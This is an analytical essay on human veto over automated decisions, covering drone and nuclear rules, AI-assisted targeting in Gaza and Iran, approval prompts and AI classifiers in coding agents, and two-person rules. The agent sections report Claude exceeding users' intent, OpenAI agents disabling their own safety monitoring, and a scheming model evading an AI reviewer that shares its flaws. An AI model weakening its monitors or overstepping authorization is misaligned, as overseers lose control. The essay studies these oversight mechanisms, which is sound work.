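Suppose a drone sent to attack a radar station comes across a column of trucks. Under the committee's draft, an operator would need a way to stop the drone from attacking the trucks. Under the HALO Act, the drone would have to wait until a commander had reviewed the new target. If the link was down, it could not attack the trucks, but it could still attack the radar station.

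It isn't always clear what counts as a new target. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is then unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The HALO Act copies the Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group", so it would have the same problem, and no operator could resolve it while the link was down.

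The act could also cause trouble by assigning the review to the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could mean a general responsible for thousands of drones, who would have to either delay operations or approve requests without reading them. The same provision calls for a commander's review before a system takes actions that break the law, which implies that the review could make them acceptable. This is presumably a drafting mistake.

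### Nuclear weapons

American policy requires human action to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. A positive action is something a person must do, so silence or a broken connection does not trigger a launch. Older safeguards, such as two-person custody and coded locks on warheads, serve a similar purpose.

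In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the American summary of the meeting. This was a political statement with no means of verification. Section 1638 is also only a statement of policy. The Senate committee's draft would be firmer because it would prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang points out that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, whereas a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

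All of these focus on the launch decision. They would permit an AI system that combines satellite and radar data, reports a 95% chance that missiles are incoming, and recommends a response within ten minutes. The president would still decide and officers would carry out the order by hand, but almost everything the president knew would have come from the software. Congress encourages some of this, since section 1638 mentions AI's potential to strengthen early warning networks and improve planning.

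In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained to the Washington Post that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack.

Petrov, who had no missiles to launch, rejected a warning before anyone above him had to decide how to respond. He could do so because he had a second source and some idea of how a real attack would look. A rule that reserves only the launch decision for humans would let software replace him. Banning AI from early warning altogether might be a mistake, since better software could recognize false alarms sooner. But someone in Petrov's position should still be able to see the data from separate sensors and contradict the software.

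### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000. An officer approved each target before a bombing. One of the six described spending about 20 seconds on each approval, mainly to check that the target was male.

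The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch any women among them, but not a civilian man who shared a militant's name or used a phone a militant once owned, two of the mistakes the officers described.

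Pressure from superiors, who the officers said kept demanding more targets, may explain such short reviews better than the number of targets does. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the job would take around 12,300 hours, or a month of full-time work for 77 officers. That is a lot of trained analysts to find during a war, and people's whereabouts would need checking again before each strike, but it doesn't look impossible for a modern army.

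The Israeli military denied most of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must independently verify each target.

In both accounts a human had to be involved, but they differ on what that human did. Six officers are more convincing than one, but the six were anonymous, and the 20-second figure describes how some of them worked, not an army-wide average. Logs showing how long reviewers spent, which files they opened and how often they refused would do much to settle this, but the military does not appear to have published any.

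### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In November 2026, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude had reportedly helped with those attacks.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That pace alone doesn't show that proper checks were impossible, though people have assumed so. Many people can review targets at the same time, and planners may have picked some of them long before the war. Twenty teams working around the clock could have given each of 1,000 targets almost half an hour. To judge the reviews, outsiders would need to know how many people took part and what they looked at, and the Pentagon does not appear to have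 released this.

One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. NOTUS describes it as a girls' school that the US military had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

The cause is disputed. Newsweek and others cite US officials who blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

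Outdated data can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that databases listed the embassy at its old address, and that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. The similarity to the reports about Minab suggests that AI may not have caused the error there, although a system that proposes targets faster can also spread old errors faster.

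If an officer approved the Minab strike, a second approval would have helped only if the second officer had known something the first did not. An officer who reads only "military facility" in the target's file has no reason to refuse. A recent satellite image might have provided a reason. Whoever gave the reported warnings might also have stopped the strike, if they had had the authority.

The American rules do not fit such cases well. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets may fall outside it. A missile that flies to a building an officer has selected is at most semi-autonomous, which exempts it from the senior review. Even the commander's review in the HALO Act would apply only if the school was not already on an authorized list. The Act's requirement to keep records of target selection and operators' actions would be more useful,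 though only after a strike.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. Reviews would then cover the databases and recommendations as well as the missile. This could also create a huge amount of work, since almost any intelligence software contributes to targeting in some way. A narrower rule might cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, and require tests of how often it nominates the wrong target and how many of those errors reviewers stop.

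### When there is no time to ask

The case against requiring human approval for each shot is strongest in missile defense, where the delay could kill the crew. A ship might detect 20 missiles 25 kilometers away, flying just above the water at 300 meters per second. They would hit in about 83 seconds. If an officer took 10 seconds to approve each interception, only eight would be approved in time, and the other twelve missiles would reach the ship.

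Requiring human approval at that speed may not protect bystanders either. In 1988 the frightened crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, had a few minutes to identify an approaching aircraft. The captain authorized a missile launch that destroyed an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

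Human approval also requires a working connection. Under a rule like the HALO Act's, an enemy who can jam a drone's radio can therefore prevent it from attacking new targets. Just Security reports that in 2025 Russia deployed an attack drone, the V2U, that can operate without a radio link and, according to Ukrainian intelligence, choose its own targets. An army whose drones must wait for a signal could lose badly to an army that uses autonomous drones.

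Still, speed is also a reason to doubt that approval accomplishes anything. A commander who wants more strikes per day without adding reviewers has to give each target less review time, and eventually the reviewer is just confirming that there is a target on the screen. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

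Both arguments can be right because they are about different targets. An incoming missile leaves no time for a review, but a strike on a building can usually wait. Waiting an hour for a new photograph of a supposed barracks rarely loses a war, and skipping the photograph could mean hitting a school full of children. Mobile missile launchers are a harder case because they may drive away within minutes and then fire at a city.

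For incoming missiles, it makes sense for people to decide in advance when to switch the defenses on, what they may shoot at and for how long, and to keep an override for mistakes. The directive's exemption for defensive systems roughly follows this approach. But an army should not extend the same permission to a list of buildings or suspected militants just because its software produces the list quickly. The urgency in those cases often comes from a schedule that the commander can change.

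## An experiment and usage logs on approving AI agents' actions

People who use AI agents to write software may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. In an experiment published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among such requests, and 86% approved it. Anthropic, the company behind the experiment, has since made an AI model the default reviewer in its coding agent, Claude Code.

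There is strong evidence that people are bad at reviewing AI agents' actions, although much of it comes from companies that sell a replacement for human review. It is less clear how well people would do if agents rarely asked for approval and gave them information worth reading.

### What can happen to one command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of old backups. The settings determine what happens next.

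A developer can veto an action when the program shows a permission prompt. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

If the developer has saved an allow-rule for commands of this type, the deletion runs at once and nobody can veto it. The developer did authorize it in a sense, but before anyone knew which folder the agent would pick.

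A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. If the backups are outside it, the deletion fails without anyone having to review it. The sandbox itself is not a human veto, but its boundary is a natural place for one. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside its sandbox and has to ask before going outside. Either the user or a separate AI agent can review these requests, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, so there is a human veto only when the user is the reviewer.

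Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, an AI model that takes a person's place in allowing or vetoing each action the agent proposes. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier should assume that the user has not authorized anything the agent chose by itself. If the user asks the agent to free up disk space without mentioning backups, the classifier should block the agent from deleting them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

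Finally, a deny rule always blocks the action it covers. Anthropic states that Claude Code checks deny rules before any others, and that the program enforces them rather than relying on the AI model to follow them. Although a person wrote the rule, it is a prohibition rather than a human veto, because nobody can approve the deletion when it comes up without first changing the rule.

Only the prompt is a human veto, and it isn't mandatory because users can usually switch it off. The closest thing to a mandatory veto is an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt for chosen actions even when the classifier handles everything else. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves actions covered by an "ask" rule, and an organization can set "ask" for the tools that connect Claude to outside services.

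### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

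The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

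Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful. This is presumably because a command that looks harmless to one reviewer often looks harmless to the other.

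Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People evidently got worse at reading the prompts, even though a prompt waits for an answer, unlike the flickering dial in the old vigilance experiments. This drop may overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

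The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved there could matter. Developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so real users could do worse with subtler ones.

One planted command per person is enough to estimate the average catch rate, but not to measure how individuals differ. Everyone might notice one dangerous command in seven, or a seventh of people might notice nearly all of them. In the second case, an employer could find the good reviewers and give them the important decisions. Planting ten commands per person, spread over several weeks, would help considerably in distinguishing these cases.

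Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its account of the experiment omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped. But Anthropic reported in March 2026 that, in an earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

The March test also included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked Claude to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

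None of these limits seems large enough to reverse a result of 89% against 13.6%. But the comparison is with a typical person clicking through prompts, and Anthropic conceded in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### What users do with their prompts

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so this alone doesn't show rubber-stamping.

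A user who refused 3% of prompts at random would stop about 3% of dangerous commands. In the experiment, testers who had already seen 50 prompts stopped about 5%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of people, but it suggests that users' decisions late in a long session are not much better than chance.

Many users have removed the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. That figure combines people who turned off one tedious prompt with people who turned off nearly all of them. A clearer measure is the 25% of interactive sessions that start with the checks off.

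As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share with very broad permissions is either about half or about a quarter. Both are high for a safeguard meant to stop rare disasters.

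*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted failures of user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). Such reports can't show how often agents damage files, but they show that a better prompt would not have reached most of these 105 users, because they weren't seeing prompts.

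Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The habit was not limited to careless developers, since the share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing code doesn't make up for approving actions too quickly, because an agent that deletes a database or reads a password file may leave no trace in the code.

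Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how quickly they approve actions. Developers working on systems that could physically hurt someone or disrupt vital operations also reported more careless approval than others, for six of the seven types of action. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Still, the results suggest that a warning or a training video probably wouldn't fix the problem.

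### Plans and prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual prompts. A plan describes in ordinary language how the agent intends to do a whole task, and the agent normally can't edit the code until the user accepts it.

Part of the explanation is probably that people read plans and ignore prompts, but the logs aren't enough to prove it. Users can answer a plan with "No, keep planning" to ask for changes, so somebody who wants the agent to start with a different file may be counted as rejecting the plan. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Most importantly, 39% is an override rate, and Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in prompts, so these figures don't show how many users would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a plan.

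There are better reasons to think that plans are easier to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, which gives users the least information. Plans and previews of file changes give them much more. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected such previews were less likely to carelessly approve several of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands.

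Users also know what they asked for, so they can recognize when a plan doesn't match it, even if they couldn't explain what each command does. About 65% of the developers in the survey had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Approving a plan can't replace a veto over the dangerous step, though. The agent writes the plan before running into most of the obstacles, and a step like "remove unused tables" doesn't identify the tables. In Claude Code, accepting a plan can also switch the session into auto mode, so the developer may not see another prompt before the agent deletes the tables. It seems best to have people approve the plan at the start and again just before anything irreversible, with a prompt that lists the tables, how much data they contain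 and whether a backup exists. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing code that is critical, security-sensitive or in production (running in the live systems that customers use).

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, make similar recommendations based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. They want prompts to make clear whether an action is reversible, and they warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. They also suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If a developer refuses to let the agent delete the backups, a plain "no" doesn't show whether the agent may delete other things or should stop deleting altogether.

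But asking for approval less often may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed during a day of travel and email went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

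One group had to approve every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaches. For another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the person. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaches, so people were no better at refusing them even with nearly half the prompts removed.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group blocked only about 40% of overreaches. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaches those rules sent to them. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though this is a guess.

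Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier task. The prompts were in plain English, and more than a third of the actions were overreaches. Some overreaches were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and it is hard to call approving those negligent. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so we can't tell from them whether fewer prompts would help after a long day.

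Wu and colleagues' survey gives a reason to let the organization, rather than each user, decide where human approval is required. Developers gave their agents different amounts of freedom for different kinds of work, such as testing or security, but the kind of work explained only 2% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%. If users choose, the strictness of the check depends much more on the user than on the type of work.

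### Automated approval becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *permission modes* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The exception is organizations that use its configuration for HIPAA (the US health privacy law), whose sessions still start with manual approval.

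OpenAI had released a similar feature for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so people made 3 decisions instead of 720.

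Anthropic argues that the change reduces harm in practice as well as in its experiment. It had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People doing delicate work on important systems may prefer manual approval, and mistakes in that work would be more serious under any kind of review. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

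The automated check fails closed in at least one important case. If Anthropic's server is reviewing a session and returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. A tired user who gets an unreadable prompt is more likely to approve it.

Neither company claims that its reviewer is good enough for everything. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An experiment in which people approved 86% of dangerous commands gives reason to doubt this advice. The advice could still be right, because a change to a bank's payment system is rarer than a file edit, and the developer can set aside an hour for it and bring in a colleague, but the experiment didn't test that kind of review.

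The bigger problem with the advice is that nothing enforces it. If a developer forgets it, the classifier decides, and although it blocks production deployments by default, it sometimes misjudges what the user has authorized. An organization that agrees with Anthropic about production changes should write an "ask" rule for them rather than rely on developers to remember.

Other companies also reserve human approval for a minority of actions. Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to confirm an action or hand back control so that the user can correct its details before it runs. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers choose for each tool whether a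 person may approve, edit or reject its use.

The option to edit an agent's proposed action is underrated. If users can only approve or refuse, someone who sees a $5,000 payment that should be $500 has to refuse it and hope the agent works out why. Being able to correct the amount also gives users a reason to read it.

### When an AI checks an AI

Automated approval looks like a good way to catch errors, but it does nothing for the other purpose of a veto, which is to make AI systems depend on people's cooperation. In auto mode, one of Anthropic's models proposes an action and another usually approves it, and the user can be asleep. If the first model had a hidden flaw or loyalty, the second might well share it, since the same company trained both. Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying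 to do.

Automation also centralizes decisions about what agents can do. Thousands of developers with different opinions used to make these decisions for their own agents, at least formally. Now a company writes one set of instructions for the classifier, which customers can adjust in places. A change to those instructions can affect everybody's agents at once, so both corrections and mistakes can spread quickly.

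This objection is less serious for coding agents, which had already mostly stopped depending on humans. Someone who approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands would do little to stop a malicious AI system, and a quarter of sessions start with the checks off. Nobody relies on a web developer's permission prompts to prevent a coup, either. The objection is more serious for agents that run parts of an army, a government or an AI company. A few human approvals could be worth keeping in those settings even if a classifier catches more errors, provided that the approvers have time, their own information and a boss who isn't the one giving the orders.

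An agent must also be unable to interfere with its reviewer, whether human or AI. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe and that the classifier is an improvement. But Willison points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

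A great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on a person or model noticing the danger in time. An agent without the password to the production database can't delete the database, even if its user approves the command. The drawback is that people increasingly want agents to do work that requires the password. Somebody still has to decide when to hand it over, but it is more realistic to expect a person to make one careful decision about access than hundreds of decisions about commands.

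## The operating record of two-person rules

AI companies use two-person rules to control access to their models, and armed forces, hospitals and airlines have used versions of them for much longer. The rules work well against one person who wants to do harm, because that person has to find an accomplice. They are worse at catching honest mistakes, since two people who see the same misleading information will often make the same mistake.

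### Two keys, or three of five

The familiar example of a two-person rule is a bank vault with two locks. Two employees have one key each, so neither can open the vault alone. This works only if neither can get the other's key. If a manager keeps spares of both keys in a drawer, one person can open the vault.

In the general form, n people hold keys and any k of them can act together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to do this with a digital secret. If any two holders should be enough, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. If three holders should be required, the line is replaced by a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

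Spare key holders keep work moving when somebody is ill. Suppose each holder is available nine times out of ten, independently of the others:

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are available | Smallest groups that could act | Refusals needed to block an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 10 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 10 | 4 |

Under a two-of-two rule, nearly one action in five has to wait. A two-of-five rule almost eliminates the delay, but any of ten different pairs could conspire. A holder who refuses also can't stop the other four, because each holder has a veto only when everyone must sign.

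A single event can also make all the holders unavailable. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, needs at least three outside key holders for the ceremonies in which it uses its most important cryptographic key. In April 2020 the pandemic kept them from traveling, so several mailed their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The ceremony succeeded, but the staff held keys that were meant to be a check on them.

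### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a dangerous request with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If their misses have correlation ρ, the probability is m² + ρm(1−m), where the second term is the covariance of their misses. For m = 0.3, both miss 9% of dangerous requests when ρ = 0 and 19.5% when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 1, they miss the same 30%, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

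The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 even though several people had to sign the transfer. Hackers had altered the software that displayed the transaction, so the signers saw a routine payment. More signers looking at the same screen would probably have approved it too.

Adding a second reviewer also doesn't make a very poor check reliable. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the planted commands. Two independent reviewers with that rate would stop 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, and with ρ = 0.5 about 19%. Matching the AI classifier, which blocked 89%, would take about fifteen independent reviewers.

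These figures assume that people review as carefully in pairs as they do alone. If each relies on the other and their miss rate rises from 30% to 55%, both will miss about 30% of harmful requests (0.55²), which is no better than one careful person. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests will also block almost 10% of them between them.

On paper, a two-person rule works better against a rogue employee. If one employee in 100 would help to steal something, two employees picked at random would both be willing about once in 10,000 times. A thief who can choose an accomplice has better odds, with a 63% chance that at least one of 99 colleagues would help, or 17% if there are only 19 colleagues. The thief still has to find that person without approaching someone who would report it, and that risk probably provides much of the protection. An organization should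 therefore keep the group of approvers small and assign one to each request, rather than let the requester choose.

### Nuclear weapons

The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorized people must be present, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures", so a guard who doesn't understand the work doesn't count. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control center must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in another center must do the same.

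In 1978 the journalist Ron Rosenbaum reported in Harper's that missile crew members had told him how one officer could turn both keys with a spoon and some string. A launch would still have required another crew. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that twice that year launch officers had left the blast door of their control center open while a crewmate slept. Officers could take turns sleeping during a 24-hour shift, but only with the door shut, because an intruder coming through an open door would have faced only one person who was awake.

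The most serious known lapse was an honest mistake. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles instead of the unarmed ones they were supposed to move. Several crews should have noticed before takeoff, but they skipped checks or assumed somebody else had done them. The bomber's navigator checked only the missiles under one wing, which were unarmed. The plane flew to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody knew the warheads had left their bunker.

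There is no known case of a rogue officer launching or detonating an American nuclear weapon. This is consistent with the two-person rule working, but it may be weak evidence because such attempts may be very rare anyway. The rule also doesn't apply to the decision to use the weapons, which the president can make alone. Two launch officers can confirm that an order is authentic, but it isn't their job to judge whether it is a good one. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

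### Nurses checking drugs

Hospitals have much better data, because nurses give drugs all day and researchers can watch them. Many require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that a completed form doesn't show that the check was independent. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what the answer should be, for instance by holding up the syringe and saying "this is five milligrams".

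Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Nurses almost always double-checked when the hospital required it, but only about 1% of the required checks were independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, did not reduce errors compared with checking by one nurse. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to. This may be because nurses ask for a second opinion when they have a doubt, and presumably want the colleague to look properly.

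*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a 2020 review of the earlier research, by Koyama and colleagues, as showing that double-checking "is not an effective intervention", which seems too strong. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites what appears to be the same review as finding too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies that compared single-checking with double-checking had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it. They therefore can't show what two independent checks would achieve, though they may show that a perfunctory second check doesn't help much.

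*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that did find a benefit. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one nurse to 2.12 with two, a 29% reduction. At that rate, nurses must double-check about 1,160 medications to prevent one error. If each check takes the second nurse two minutes, preventing one error takes about 39 hours of work. This could easily be worthwhile for chemotherapy, where an error can kill, but not for vitamin tablets.

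Simulations show how double-checks fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have intercepted, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the mistake. The checks in the other cases apparently didn't cover that step. Careful checking is especially hard in an emergency, but staff also skipped most of the procedure in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in giving opioids safely. The typical participant performed only one of the seven items on the double-check list, but spotted or avoided six of the eight planted errors and hazards.

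Hospitals could reserve the second nurse for the riskiest drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, is a poor reason to make nurses check every drug instead, particularly when a shortage of second nurses is already one of the reasons they skip checks. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. If the missing checks had caused the errors, the units without any should have done worst, so the difference may come from how units record errors or what patients they treat.

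### The cockpit rule after Germanwings

On March 24, 2015, Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. AINonline (2015) reported that American regulations already required a second crew member there. Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, adopted the practice one day after its chief executive said he saw no reason to change.

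When a pilot leaves the cockpit to use the toilet, the second person is usually a flight attendant, who can't fly the plane. The cockpit rule is weaker than a missile crew's two keys because the remaining pilot can act without the attendant's approval. But the attendant can open the door for the other pilot, and the presence of a witness might deter somebody planning a crash.

In 2016 EASA changed its advice on the two-person cockpit rule to let each airline decide after assessing the risks. German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017, and their association said it created other risks without improving security, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). Australia's regulator also relaxed its rule. AirlineRatings' *Australia eases Germanwings two-person cockpit rule* reports that the regulator found the second person could distract the pilot, bump a switch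 or be needed in the cabin, and that the practice gave intruders another chance to enter the cockpit.

EASA changed its position again on May 18, 2026, when it issued *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, which recommends two people in the cockpit throughout the flight, mainly because a lone pilot might fall ill. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the plane flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control. EASA says that countries with mandatory rules, such as the United States, China and Japan, and European airlines that kept the practice have seen no new risks that outweigh those of a locked-out pilot. The recommendation isn't binding, and national authorities can accept other measures that are equally safe.

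The German association and EASA weighed similar risks and reached opposite conclusions. Crash statistics are unlikely to settle the matter, because pilots so rarely crash planes deliberately. Illness is a more convincing reason for the rule than deliberate crashes, since an attendant can easily let the captain back in when the co-pilot has fainted but may not be able to overpower a pilot who is determined to crash. EASA also wants airlines to train attendants for this job, which should reduce the distractions that worried the Australians.

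### Access to AI models

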